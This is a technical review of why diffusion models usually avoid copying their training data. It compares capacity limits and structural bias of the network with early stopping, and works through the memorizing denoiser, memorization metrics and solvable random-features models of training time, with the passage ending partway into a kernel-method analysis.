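# Early stopping and network architecture as explanations for why generative models do not memorize their training data

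## Background: the training objective and the two explanations

A diffusion model generates data, most often images but also video, text and protein structures, by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, works this way. The model learns from a finite set of training examples. In *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2023) show that the usual training objective has an exact solution, and that a model which reached it could only output copies of its training examples. Researchers call this copying memorization, and it is uncommon in practice. When Gu and colleagues trained a standard image model on the 50,000 small photographs in CIFAR-10 and generated 10,000 images from it, none counted as a copy.

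The exact solution to a generative model's training problem would reproduce the training data, but trained models normally don't reach it. One explanation is that the network may be too small to store the training set, or built in a way that makes whole examples hard to store. Another is that the network learns the general pattern of the data early in training and the individual examples much later, so training normally ends before copying begins. Which explanation is right matters for privacy and copyright, because training sets can contain private or copyrighted images, and researchers have already extracted some training images from public models. If the network itself prevents copying, a developer can train for as long as the budget allows. If ending training early prevents it, a longer run, or an equally long run on a smaller dataset, could begin to reproduce private or copyrighted material.

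### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Let y be the list of pixel values in a training image. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each value gives x = y + σε, where ε is a list of independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The image looks grainy when σ is small and like pure noise when σ is far larger than the spread of the pixel values. The letter t stands for the noise level, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise at that level. Many theoretical papers also shrink the image as they add noise, so that x = e^(−t) y + √(1 − e^(−2t)) ε. This rescales the formulas below but does not change the argument.

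Adding noise requires no learning; the network has to learn the way back. At each training step, a program picks some training images at random, picks noise levels, adds the noise, and feeds the noisy images and their noise levels to a neural network. It compares the network's output with the clean images and adjusts the network's parameters slightly to shrink the squared error. For one noise level, the quantity that training tries to make small is

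L(D; σ) = (1/n) Σᵢ E ‖D(yᵢ + σε; σ) − yᵢ‖²

Here n is the number of training examples, y₁ to yₙ are the examples, D is the denoiser (the function the network computes), and E is the average over the random noise. The full objective, the denoising score matching loss, sums this expression over all noise levels. Papers on this subject also often use p for the number of network parameters and τ for training time, counted in optimizer steps.

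The word "score" in the name refers to the direction in which a noisy input becomes more probable. A denoiser yields the score directly, as Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, set out:

score(x; σ) = (D(x; σ) − x) / σ²

The score points from the noisy input towards the denoiser's best guess at the clean image. Some papers train the network to output the score s, with the loss ‖σ s(x) + ε‖², which differs from the loss above only by a factor of σ².

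Generation follows the score from high noise to low. In the simplest version, a sampler starts with pure noise and moves from noise σ to a smaller noise σ′ by the rule

x′ = (σ′/σ) x + (1 − σ′/σ) D(x; σ)

Halving the noise thus moves the picture halfway towards the current guess. The denoiser makes its next guess from the new picture, and the process repeats at lower and lower noise. On the last step σ′ is zero, so the first term vanishes and the output is the denoiser's final guess, made at very low noise.

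### The exact solution and why it copies

Suppose that a network could compute any function at all, and that training drove the loss to its lowest possible value. One can work out the resulting denoiser by fixing a noisy input x and asking which training images might have produced it. Every training image could have, since Gaussian noise can in principle take any value, but images close to x are far likelier sources than distant ones. At that x the loss is a weighted sum of squared distances between D(x) and the training images, and setting its derivative to zero gives the weighted average:

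D(x; σ) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) yᵢ, with wᵢ(x) = exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − yⱼ‖²/2σ²)

The weights are a softmax, so they are positive and add up to one. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) calls this function the "memorizing denoiser."

The denoiser's behaviour depends on the noise level σ. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026) work out both extremes in *Beyond Sample Copying*. As σ grows without limit, all the weights become equal and the denoiser returns the mean of the training set, whatever the input. As σ shrinks to zero, the weight on the nearest training image approaches one and the denoiser returns that image. The sampler outputs the denoiser's guess at the end of this descent, so it outputs a training example.

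This denoiser corresponds to the empirical score, which is the score of the training set alone. A model that generalizes approximates the population score, which is the score of the true distribution from which the training examples came. The training loss depends on the data only through the n examples, so the empirical score minimizes it. The empirical score reproduces training examples unless n grows exponentially with the number of dimensions of the data, as Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*. In practice, copying disappears at far smaller dataset sizes.

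A dataset of two numbers, +1 and −1, makes the difference between the two scores easy to compute. The weighted average then reduces to

D(x; σ) = tanh(x/σ²)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to +1. For comparison, suppose that the two numbers were draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The denoiser for that true distribution is x/(1 + σ²). For the input x = 0.2 the two denoisers give the following values.

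| Noise σ | Weight on the point +1 | Empirical denoiser | Population denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 83% | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 99% | 0.98 | 0.18 |

At high noise, the population and empirical denoisers barely differ. At σ = 0.3, the population denoiser leaves the input of 0.2 almost unchanged, as it should, since 0.2 is an ordinary value for that bell curve. The empirical denoiser moves it to the training point. The gap between the scores is even larger, with a population score of −0.18 and an empirical score of +8.6.

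A sampler that follows the empirical denoiser from any positive number ends at +1, and from any negative number at −1. *The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion models* (Ambrogioni, 2023) compares this process to a magnet that becomes magnetized in one direction as it cools. A point is at rest when x equals tanh(x/σ²). While σ is 1 or more, the only such point is zero. Below 1, two more appear, near ±0.7 at σ = 0.9 and ±0.999 at σ = 0.5. They converge on the two data points as σ falls, as *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (2023) describes for the same dataset. A network that generalizes has to avoid this split, and the resulting error on the training loss is why it produces anything new.

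### Measuring copies, quality and overfitting

The most common test for memorization compares a generated image's pixel-by-pixel distances to its nearest and second-nearest training images. The image counts as memorized if the first distance is less than 1/3 of the second. For example, an image at distances 4 and 20 counts as memorized because the ratio is 0.2. Gu and colleagues credit this criterion to *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize when They Fail to Memorize*, by Yoon, Choi and colleagues, and report that the threshold matches what people perceive as a copy. The memorization fraction is the share of generated images that meet the criterion. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) stresses that the test does not require a generated image to match a training image exactly.

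The threshold is a convention that varies between papers. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) counts an image as memorized if its nearest neighbour is only 1.5 times closer than the next. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026) notes that memorization has no unique operational definition and that comparable thresholds across models are hard to choose. The ratio can also miss copies of a picture that appears twice in the training set, because a slightly imperfect replica is about equally far from both, which makes the ratio close to one. Pixel distance is also a crude measure. *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (2021) argues that nearest-neighbour tests need a meaningful distance, which is hard to find for data with thousands of dimensions.

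A copy-detection network offers another way to measure memorization. It is trained to give an image and edited versions of that image similar lists of features, so it can still detect a copy that has been shifted or recoloured. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) uses one such network, SSCD, and counts a generated image as memorized if its similarity to some training image exceeds 0.6. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives the same cut-off as an alternative to the ratio test.

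The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures image quality by comparing generated images with a reference set of real images. A fixed image-recognition network called Inception extracts features from both sets, and FID is the distance between the sets' feature means and covariances. Lower values are better. FID is a poor measure of copying because a model that returns real photographs has excellent statistics, and Gu and colleagues found it close to its best value in models that memorize heavily. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) treats FID as secondary because reproducing images from a finite reference set can lower the distance. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, avoid this problem by using a reference set much larger than the training subset, so that a model that only repeats its training examples loses diversity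 and its FID rises.

The last common measure is the gap between the loss on the training examples and the loss on examples held out of training. The two losses agree if the network approximates the population score. If the network overfits by drifting towards the empirical score, the training loss keeps falling while the held-out loss levels off or rises.

Marion and Wu distinguish novelty, the absence of copies, from fidelity, the closeness of the generated samples to the true distribution. A model that outputs pure noise has perfect novelty but no fidelity, and one that copies its training set has high fidelity but no novelty. Generalization requires both, so a low memorization fraction alone does not show that a model generalizes, since a badly trained network can also have a low fraction.

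Overfitting can also occur without memorization. In Bonnaire and colleagues' runs, the held-out loss consistently diverged from the training loss first, and copies appeared only after further training. Kaiser and Kollmann find a gap between the two losses in leading image models, largest at intermediate noise levels and growing during training. They argue that such differences in how a model treats training and unseen data exist whether or not any given sample is a verbatim copy. Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, analyse an idealised, very wide network whose parameters barely move during training. They prove that its training loss can fall to zero without its samples collapsing onto the training examples. The network still fails to generalize, because at about the same point it loses the structure of the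 data and its score decays to that of pure noise. The result does not transfer directly to image generators, since the idealised network can produce at most Gaussian samples, but it does prove that a loss gap is not a reliable measure of how much a model copies.

The distinction also affects when memorization is said to begin. Favero and colleagues, like Marion and Wu, place its onset at the point where the two losses diverge. The memorization time τ_mem, in the stricter sense, is the training time at which copies start to appear, which is somewhat later given the lag that Bonnaire and colleagues report.

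### The two explanations

Architectural regularization is the avoidance of memorization because of the network itself. It comes in two versions that make different predictions about larger networks.

A capacity limit means that the network has too few parameters to represent the empirical score. That function has a sharp feature around every training example, so its complexity grows with the number of examples n, while the number of parameters p is fixed. When n is large enough, the network can't fit all those features, and the best it can do is learn a smooth function that fits all the examples tolerably well. Yoon and colleagues stated this view in the title of their paper and called memorization and generalization mutually exclusive. When Gu and colleagues' model produced no copies, they hypothesised that its default configuration lacked the capacity to memorize 50,000 images. The capacity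 threshold n*(p) is the number of examples above which a network with p parameters does not memorize, however long it trains. If this explanation is right, a larger network trained on the same data would copy its training examples.

A structural bias means that a network's design makes some functions easy and others hard for it to compute, whatever its size. Convolutional networks, the traditional choice for images, compute each output pixel mainly from nearby input pixels (locality) and apply the same computation at every position (weight sharing). The memorizing denoiser is hard for such a network to compute because it weights each training image according to the distance between that whole image and the whole noisy image. A strictly local network cannot compute that distance, even with a billion parameters. Most networks in use are not strictly local, so their design disfavors the memorizing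 denoiser but does not rule it out.

Dynamical regularization means that a model avoids memorization because training learns the population score first and stops before fitting the empirical score. Its defenders grant that the network could store the training set. In Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments, the time at which samples first become good, τ_gen, does not depend on the number of training examples n. The time at which memorization begins, τ_mem, grows in proportion to n, because gradient descent fits the sharp features around single examples last. With enough data, training on any ordinary compute budget therefore ends before τ_mem. Early stopping here includes both deliberately ending training before the loss reaches its minimum and simply running out of compute. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a strict separation of timescales.

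A large learning rate can also affect memorization, because large optimizer steps cannot settle into a very narrow minimum and the minimum at the empirical score is typically narrow. Marion and Wu list this effect alongside early stopping as a regularizer that comes from the optimizer, but it changes where training would finish, not how soon it gets there.

Opinion currently leans towards the dynamical account. According to Marion and Wu, early stopping and the growth of τ_mem with n have "largely resolved" the question of why large models do not memorize. But their experiments used only one family of networks and did not examine structural bias, because they considered different architectures hard to compare in a controlled way. Bonnaire and colleagues argue that structural biases cannot be the main cause of the change from copying to novelty as the dataset grows, because it occurs even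 in networks that have all the usual ones. This shows that these biases are not enough to prevent memorization when data are scarce, but leaves open how much they contribute when data are plentiful.

The explanations differ most clearly in what they imply would happen if training never stopped. Under a capacity limit, the model would never copy its training data, whereas under dynamical regularization it eventually would. Structural bias is harder to classify. An architecture that rules out the copying solution acts like a capacity limit, but one that only disfavors it might delay copying, which would look like dynamical regularization in a training curve.

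### A map with room for both

Bonnaire and colleagues put the capacity limit and early stopping on one diagram, with the number of parameters p on one axis and the number of training examples n on the other.

```
 n (training examples)
 ^
 |                                               . n*(p)
 |  ARCHITECTURAL REGULARIZATION              .
 |  no copies, however long                .
 |  training lasts                      .
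 |                                   .   DYNAMICAL REGULARIZATION
 |                                .      no copies if training stops
 |                             .         between τ_gen and τ_mem
 |                          .
 |                       .
 | - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - -
 |  MEMORIZATION
 |  copies appear by the time samples become good
 +--------------------------------------------------------------> p


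(parameters)
```

In the diagram, a network of fixed size passes through three regions as the number of training examples n grows. With very few examples, the network starts copying before its samples are any good, so no stopping time helps. With more examples, the samples become good at τ_gen, before copying starts at τ_mem, and stopping between the two gives good, novel samples from a network that could have memorized the whole training set. This window widens as n grows. Past n*(p), the network can no longer represent the empirical score, so the stopping time no longer affects copying. A larger network raises n*(p) and so enlarges the middle region.

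The evidence for the three regions is uneven. Bonnaire and colleagues measured the lower boundary with U-Nets, a standard convolutional design for diffusion models, at three sizes between 1 and 16 million parameters, trained on small grayscale photographs of faces. They looked for the smallest dataset that gave no copies when training stopped at τ_gen, three times τ_gen and eight times τ_gen. This boundary rose with training time. They expect it to settle at n*(p) as training time goes to infinity, but that is an extrapolation, so for these networks the line between the two kinds of regularization is a prediction. The diagram also has no axis for structural bias. The threshold n*(p) depends on the network's design as well as its size, so two designs with equal p could have quite different thresholds.

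A model in use that produces no copies could sit in either of the upper regions, and one cannot tell from its samples which.

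## Theory of fully trained models: limits set by the network

One way to isolate the network's contribution is to compute the parameters that minimize the training loss, which is where training would end if it ran forever, and check whether the resulting model copies its training data. Nobody can do this calculation for the networks used in practice, but it can be done for a few simplified ones. For those, the outcome depends on how the number of training examples n compares with the size of the network.

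### A network simple enough to solve

George, Veiga and Macris (2025), in *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features*, solved the random-features model, a two-layer network whose first layer is random and frozen:

s(x) = (1/√p) A ρ(Wx/√d)

Here x is a noisy input with d values, and W is a matrix of random numbers with p rows. Multiplying x by W gives p numbers, and a nonlinear function ρ, such as one that sets negative values to zero, turns them into p features. The matrix A combines the features into the output. Training adjusts only A. The loss is quadratic in A, so linear algebra gives its minimum directly, without gradient descent. By convention, p is the number of features in this model, so the number of trainable parameters is p × d.

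The other assumptions are strong. The data come from a d-dimensional bell curve, every noise level gets its own network, and a small ridge penalty in the loss discourages large weights. George and colleagues let d, n and p grow together in fixed proportion. In that limit, the average training and test errors converge to values given by a system of four algebraic equations, so one can plot them for any network size, dataset size and noise level.

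The errors also depend on m, the number of noisy copies of each training example in the loss. George and colleagues solved the cases m = 1 and m = ∞. The infinite case is closer to practice, because training draws fresh noise each time it revisits an example. In that case, at a low noise level, the errors behave differently on either side of p = n. When p is well below n, the test error is small and the training error barely changes as the network grows. The test error rises steeply as p approaches n. When p is well above n, the training error is small and the test error is large, because the network has come close to the empirical score.

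The formula for the best A shows why the change happens at p = n. To lower the training loss at low noise, the network must separate the noise from the rest of its input. The first layer maps the n clean training examples to n points in p dimensions. If p is smaller than n, these points spread over every direction, so a shift caused by noise looks much like a shift from one image to another, and A cannot separate the two. If p is larger than n, the clean examples have no component along at least p − n directions, so anything that appears there must be noise. The best A puts very large weights on these directions, in inverse proportion to the noise variance, and the network then outputs the steep score that leads back to the nearest training example. So n*(p) = p in this model, and with more examples than features, the network does not reach the empirical score however long it trains.

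George and colleagues use "memorization" to mean closeness to the empirical score, but they also tested for copying. They noised a training example to a moderate level (t = 0.1), ran the sampler from there, and used the one-third distance test to check whether it returned to a training example. With 50 noise draws per example, it mostly did when n was below p and never did when n was above p. Starting near a training example makes copying more likely, so the experiment overestimates how often the larger networks would copy when starting from pure noise. It also makes the absence of copies from the smaller networks more convincing.

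### What a finite number of noise draws changes

With m = 1, the test error at low noise stays at least a hundred times smaller than with m = ∞, and it falls again as p grows beyond n. This is the "double descent" seen in ordinary regression, where a network predicts one fixed answer for each input. There the test error peaks when the network is just large enough to fit its training data, then drops as the network grows, often to its lowest value. Researchers call a harmless perfect fit "benign overfitting", and it is a large part of why they stopped worrying about oversized networks. The bad behaviour of oversized diffusion models is therefore a puzzle, since their training is also a regression.

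*Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) resolved the puzzle by solving the same model for every finite m, where m is the number of fixed noise draws per training example. With n examples, the network trains on nm noisy images. In ordinary training, m is roughly the number of passes through the dataset, about 2,000 for a standard model on CIFAR-10. With almost no ridge penalty, the test loss at a low noise level goes through four stages as the network grows.

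| Number of features p | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Below n | Falls, and depends on p alone |
| Between n and nm | Rises, and depends on the ratio p/n |
| Equal to nm | Peaks |
| Above nm | Drops to a plateau above its earlier minimum |

The peak occurs at p = nm because the network then has as many trainable weights (pd) as output values to fit (d for each of the nm noisy images). The training loss reaches zero at this point. The plateau after the peak is higher at lower noise levels.

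To explain the plateau, Urfin and colleagues split the error into bias and variance. They consider many networks, each trained on a different training set from the same distribution. The variance measures how much the networks' scores differ from one another, and the bias measures how far their average lies from the population score. A small network has a large bias because it is too simple, and the bias shrinks as p grows. Around p = n the bias starts to grow, because each network approaches the empirical score of its own training set, and the average of many empirical scores is not the population score. The variance peaks at p = nm and then decays, as in regression. In regression the bias also keeps shrinking, so the overfitting ends up harmless, but here the bias grows until it levels off, and the error never returns to its earlier minimum.

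Benign overfitting occurs in these models, but with respect to the wrong target. Among the networks that fit all nm noisy images perfectly, training selects one that also handles fresh noise on the same training images very well. Such a network is close to the empirical score, so Urfin and colleagues call the overfitting "malign". The harm is already visible at m = 2. As m goes to infinity, the peak moves to infinitely large networks, leaving a U-shaped curve. With m in the thousands, any realistic network trained to completion would be on the rising side of the U, far short of the peak.

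The rise starts near p = n whatever the value of m, so the threshold n* = p survives. But it doesn't follow that a small network is the best protection. When Urfin and colleagues tuned the ridge penalty separately for each network size, the test loss fell steadily as p grew, and a large penalized network beat every unpenalized one. A network too small to copy therefore generalizes worse than a large network that something else holds back. (Early stopping can play the same part as the penalty, which is a matter for the theory of training time.)

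### A conflict that no architecture avoids

The random-features model is a very particular network, and one might hope that a better design could minimize the training loss and still generalize. Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models*, prove that this is impossible unless n is exponentially large in the dimension of the data. Their starting point is a short lemma. For any function s whatsoever, at any noise level, and on average over training sets,

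(error of s against the empirical score) + (error of s against the population score) ≥ ½ × (gap between the two scores)

where errors and gap are averages of squared distances. If two scores lie far apart, no single function can be close to both. The gap grows without limit as the noise goes to zero, provided that the true distribution is smooth.

The main theorem adds up the errors over all noise levels above some smallest one. In its simplest version, if both totals are at most 1/32, then

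n ≥ (8√d σ)^(−d′/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise at the smallest level and d′ is the intrinsic dimension of the data, meaning the number of independent directions in which the data really vary. For images d′ is far smaller than the number of pixel values d.

The bound is too weak to matter at the noise levels people use, which limits the theorem's usefulness. Many implementations stop at a smallest noise time t of 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁵. In the version of the process where σ² = 2t, the value 10⁻⁵ gives σ ≈ 0.0045. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has d = 3,072 values, so 8√d σ is about 2. The bound raises this number to a negative power, so it requires less than one training example. It requires more than one only when 8√d σ is below 1, which happens when t is below about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. At that threshold σ is about 0.0023, less than a third of one brightness step if pixel values run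 from −1 to 1 in the usual 256 steps. The required number of examples then grows quickly as t decreases. With an intrinsic dimension of 30, it is about 1,100 at t = 10⁻⁶ and about 35 billion at t = 10⁻⁷.

So the explicit bound does not support the claim by Farghly and colleagues that benign overfitting is absent "in most practical settings". Their lemma supports it much better. For example, if the data follow a bell curve with variance 1 in each of 3,072 dimensions and the noise has σ = 0.1, every noisy example is still far closer to its own source than to any other training example. The empirical score therefore points back to the source, and the gap between the two scores is d/(σ²(1 + σ²)), or about 300,000. The two errors must then sum to at least 150,000. If the data vary in only 30 directions, they must still sum to at least about 1,500. Both numbers are far larger than 1/32, and every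 image model passes through this noise level.

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models*. They prove that the population score's training loss exceeds the empirical score's by exactly this gap, formally called the Fisher divergence. They also show that, for data in well-separated clusters, the gap is at least of order d/σ² at low noise, even when n grows as fast as any power of d.

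The threshold of 1/32 is very strict. In one version of the theorem, a model counts as generalizing if its distribution is within 1/32 of the true distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The threshold applies to the whole image, which allows only about 0.00001 per pixel value. Image generators that produce good new pictures may well miss this target, so the theorem does not rule out a model that overfits somewhat and still generates decent novel samples.

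The theorem rules out benign overfitting as the reason large diffusion models generate novel samples. A model that generalizes must keep its training loss clearly above the minimum. This can happen because the network is too small to go lower or because training stopped early, and the theorem does not distinguish between these two explanations. The benign case m = 1 does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem's training loss averages over all possible noise, and a network that perfectly fits one noisy copy of each image can still have a large error on that average.

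Farghly and colleagues show how denoising differs from regression in an even simpler network, without the nonlinear function. Suppose that the training examples do not vary at all along some direction, as must happen when n is smaller than d. In regression, many solutions fit the data equally well, and training tends to choose the one whose output does not change along that direction, which is often harmless. Denoising has only one solution, because the added noise varies the input in every direction. Along the unseen direction, all the variation in the noisy training data is noise, so the network learns to remove all of it. Its score there has slope −1/σ², which is −100 at σ = 0.1, while the true slope for data with variance 1 is −0.99. Adding parameters does not change this, because the solution is already unique once the network has at least d features.

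### One network for all noise levels

The calculations so far treat each noise level separately, whereas a real diffusion model uses one network for all of them. Farghly and colleagues examine the extreme case, a linear network that does not receive the noise level as an input and so must use the same function at every noise level. Its best solution has the same form as before, except that the average noise variance replaces the variance at each level.

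If two noise levels, σ = 0.1 and σ = 1, have equal weight in the loss, the average noise variance is 0.505. The slope along the unseen direction is then −1/0.505, or about −2, instead of the −100 it would be for σ = 0.1 alone. Training on high-noise images makes the slope shallower, and the network can't use a steeper slope only when the noise is low. This also makes the network somewhat less accurate in other directions. Along a direction in which the training data vary normally, with variance 1, the slope at σ = 0.1 should be −0.99, but the shared network gives −0.66.

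Farghly and colleagues show that sharing one linear network across noise levels is mathematically the same as training it at a single low noise level with a ridge penalty. The penalty has the effect of adding a constant to the data's variance in every direction, which barely affects directions where the data vary a lot and strongly damps those where they vary little. Its strength is proportional to the average noise variance minus the variance at that level, so it is greatest at the lowest noise levels, which determine whether the model copies its training data. With this penalty, the test error no longer explodes as the noise shrinks, and the training loss can't become arbitrarily small.

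Longer training does not remove this effect, so it belongs with the structural biases. Its strength in practice is harder to judge, because real networks receive the noise level as an input and can in principle behave quite differently at each level. The model of George and colleagues uses an independent network for every noise level, so it leaves the effect out entirely, and the threshold n* = p may overstate how readily a shared network copies its training data. Farghly and colleagues saw the same trade-off in a U-Net without the noise-level input, where widening the range of noise levels first lowered the test error and then raised it.

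### How much capacity copying takes

A limit on network capacity can explain the lack of memorization only if the empirical score needs a larger network than the population score does. Ye and colleagues give bounds for both, using networks of ReLU units (units that output zero for negative inputs). A network whose parameter count grows in proportion to n, up to logarithmic factors, is large enough to approximate the empirical score. About e^(−d/(2β)) parameters are enough to approximate the population score within an error e, where β measures how smooth the true distribution is. This number does not depend on n, and they conclude that copying requires a network that grows with the dataset, while the population score has a compact representation.

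The theorem is weaker than that conclusion. Both results are upper bounds, so they show that networks of a certain size suffice but don't rule out smaller ones. The word "compact" is also misleading for images. With d = 3,072, β = 2 and an error of 0.1, the bound for generalizing is 10^768 parameters, vastly larger than the bound for copying any real dataset. Real images presumably have much more structure than smoothness alone, and a network that exploited it could be far smaller, but the theorem does not cover that case.

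Ye and colleagues prove a firmer result about steepness, that for well-separated training examples the maximum steepness of the empirical score always grows like 1/σ⁴ times the squared distance between examples. In the dataset of two numbers, +1 and −1, the slope of the empirical score at the midpoint is 1/σ⁴ − 1/σ², which is about 112 at σ = 0.3. For a bell curve with variance 1, the slope at the same noise level is −0.92. A network that cannot produce steep functions, for instance because weight decay kept its weights small during training, cannot represent the empirical score exactly at low noise. It might still copy training examples, because the steepest places lie midway between them. Lightly noised images almost never fall there, so errors in those places barely raise the training loss.

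*On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* studies capacity by comparing losses directly. The data come from K bell-shaped clusters in d dimensions. The network is the exact denoiser for a mixture of M clusters, and training can move the M centres and change their common width. With M = K, the network can match the true distribution. With M = n, the number of training examples, it can put one centre on each example and shrink the width to zero, which gives the memorizing denoiser. For M between K and n, it can copy M of the examples and ignore the rest.

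The hypothesis is that training ends in whichever state has the lower training loss: partial copying or the true distribution. Both losses have simple approximations when d is large. Write v for the variance within a cluster and ψ for the signal-to-noise ratio at a given noise level. Relative to the full memorizing denoiser, the extra losses are

true distribution: dv / (ψv + 1)

partial copying: C (1 − M/n) dv, with C between 1 and 2

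A network that copies only part of its training data has zero training loss on the M examples it stores. For each of the others, it has to guess a stored example instead, and the error is about the squared distance between two members of the same cluster. The loss falls as M grows and eventually drops below the loss of the true distribution. This crossover occurs at a value of M proportional to n. For example, at a single noise level with ψv = 1 and C = 2, it occurs at M = 0.75n.

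Networks trained by gradient descent switched from novel samples to copies as M grew, at about M = 0.8n over a range of values of n, d and K. The predicted crossover depends on how much weight each noise level gets, and the experimenters fitted those weights to match the observed switch, so the figure 0.8 is fitted. The theory did predict in advance that the crossover would depend linearly on n, and the fitted weights also located the switch very accurately in settings not used for the fit.

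A network can copy its training data even when it has too little capacity to represent the empirical score. This happens between M = 0.8n and M = n, where storing most of the training set gives a lower loss than learning the distribution. The larger networks copy because doing so lowers the training loss, even though any network with M above K can represent the true distribution equally well.

The two solvable models give nearly the same threshold when it is measured in trainable parameters. The random-features network has pd parameters and starts to overfit at p = n, and the mixture network has about Md and starts to copy at M = 0.8n. Both thresholds are roughly the number of values in the training set, which for CIFAR-10 is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. But parameter count is a poor guide to what a convolutional network can store, because a convolutional network shares weights between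 positions in the image and neither model does. Urfin and colleagues found the peak in their U-Nets near the nmd parameters that simple counting predicts, but because of this weight sharing they do not expect the rule to hold in general.

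## Theory of training time: why copying is learned late

When training stops early, what a large network generates depends on how much of the empirical score it has learned by then. The random-features model can be solved exactly in this case too, because gradient descent on its quadratic loss has a formula at every training time.

### Two speeds of learning

Bonnaire and colleagues worked out this formula for one noise level and for data from a bell curve with the same variance in all d dimensions. They start the trainable weights A at zero and take the limit of very small steps, in which training becomes a continuous process called gradient flow. In their calculation τ is the number of steps times the learning rate, divided by d². The weights obey

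dA/dτ = −2σ² (d/p) A U + (a fixed matrix)

where σ² is the variance of the noise and U is a p × p matrix. Each entry of U is the product of two features, averaged over all noisy versions of the training images.

This equation is linear in A, so it splits into p separate equations, one for each eigenvector of U. An eigenvector is a direction in the space of features that U only stretches, and its eigenvalue λ is the stretch factor. Along each eigenvector the weights move from zero towards their final value, and by time τ they have covered the fraction

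1 − exp(−2σ²λτ d/p)

of the way. Learning along a direction therefore takes a time of about p/(dσ²λ), which is short for large eigenvalues and long for small ones.

To find the eigenvalues, Bonnaire and colleagues use a theorem that allows them to replace the nonlinear function ρ with a simpler stand-in when n, p and d are all large. The p features of a training image then consist of a part that is linear in the image and a remainder that behaves like p independent random numbers with variance v². The linear parts of all the images lie in the same d directions, so the contributions of the images add up there. The eigenvalues in these directions are about μ²p/d, where μ is a constant that depends on ρ. When this value goes into the formula for the learning time, p cancels and n never appears:

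τ_gen ≈ 1/(σ²μ²)

During this time the network learns the overall spread of the data, and the training and test losses fall together.

The remainders do not add up, because each training image has its own random direction. That direction has a squared length of about v²p, and each image has weight 1/n in the average that defines U. The eigenvalue is therefore about v²p/n, which shrinks as the dataset grows. These are the directions in which the network fits individual examples. When n is not much smaller than p, the n random directions overlap, and their eigenvalues spread over a range with the lower edge

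λ_min = s² + v²(1 − √(p/n))²

where s² is another constant, which vanishes as the noise goes to zero. The direction at this edge takes the longest to learn, and it sets the second time scale:

τ_mem = p/(dσ²λ_min)

If p is larger than n + d, the other p − n − d directions have eigenvalue s², and learning along them doesn't change the training or test loss.

### When the delay is proportional to n

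If p is far larger than n and the noise is low, the lower edge is close to v²p/n. The number of features cancels again, and τ_mem is about n/(dσ²v²), so doubling the dataset doubles τ_mem. The delay comes from the weight 1/n that each example has in the loss, not from how often examples are repeated. Gradient flow uses every example at every moment, and Bonnaire and colleagues found the same proportionality in U-Nets that processed the whole dataset at each step.

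When n is closer to p, the growth is no longer linear. The table uses p/d = 64, as in Bonnaire and colleagues' plots of the model. The fourth column gives τ_mem in the limit of vanishing noise, in units of 1/(σ²v²). The last column gives it at t = 0.1, the noise level of their plots, with ρ = tanh, for which s² and v² are both about 0.014.

| n/d | p/n | (1 − √(p/n))² | τ_mem, vanishing noise | τ_mem, t = 0.1 |
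|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 9 | 7 | 2,500 |
| 16 | 4 | 1 | 64 | 13,000 |
| 32 | 2 | 0.17 | 373 | 22,000 |

At vanishing noise, four times as much data delays overfitting by a factor of nine, and a further doubling delays it by a factor of almost six. The reason is easier to see when one writes the time as

τ_mem = (n/d) / (σ²v² (1 − √(n/p))²)

The squared bracket is nearly 1 when n is tiny compared with p. At n = p/1,000 it changes the result by only 7%. As n approaches p, the bracket goes to zero and the time grows much faster than n. The constant s² limits this growth, which is why the last column rises more slowly. Once n is far above p, λ_min settles at s² + v² and the time stops depending on n. The stopping time hardly matters there, because n is past the capacity threshold.

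The gap between the two time scales is large throughout. At t = 0.1, τ_gen is about 15, compared with 2,500 for the smallest dataset in the table. More data also brings the network closer to the population score before overfitting starts. Bonnaire and colleagues found numerically that this distance shrinks roughly as 1/√(n/d).

### The weight of a single example

The random-features model is only one kind of network, and its data are only a bell curve. Favero and colleagues derive the same dependence on n for a broader class, kernel methods, which describe very wide networks whose parameters barely move during training. A kernel K(x, y) measures how much a correction to the network's output at y also changes its output at x. Favero and colleagues assume that K depends only on the distance r between x and y, and that for small r it falls off as

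K = κ(0) − C r^ν

The exponent ν describes the shape of the kernel's peak, which is pointed for ν = 1 and rounded for ν = 2.

At low noise, the empirical score close to a training example points toward that example. Favero and colleagues divide this field into small pieces called scorelets. Each scorelet corresponds to one training example and one direction. It is positive on one side of the example, negative on the other, and zero beyond a distance of order σ. To memorize an example, a network has to learn its scorelets.

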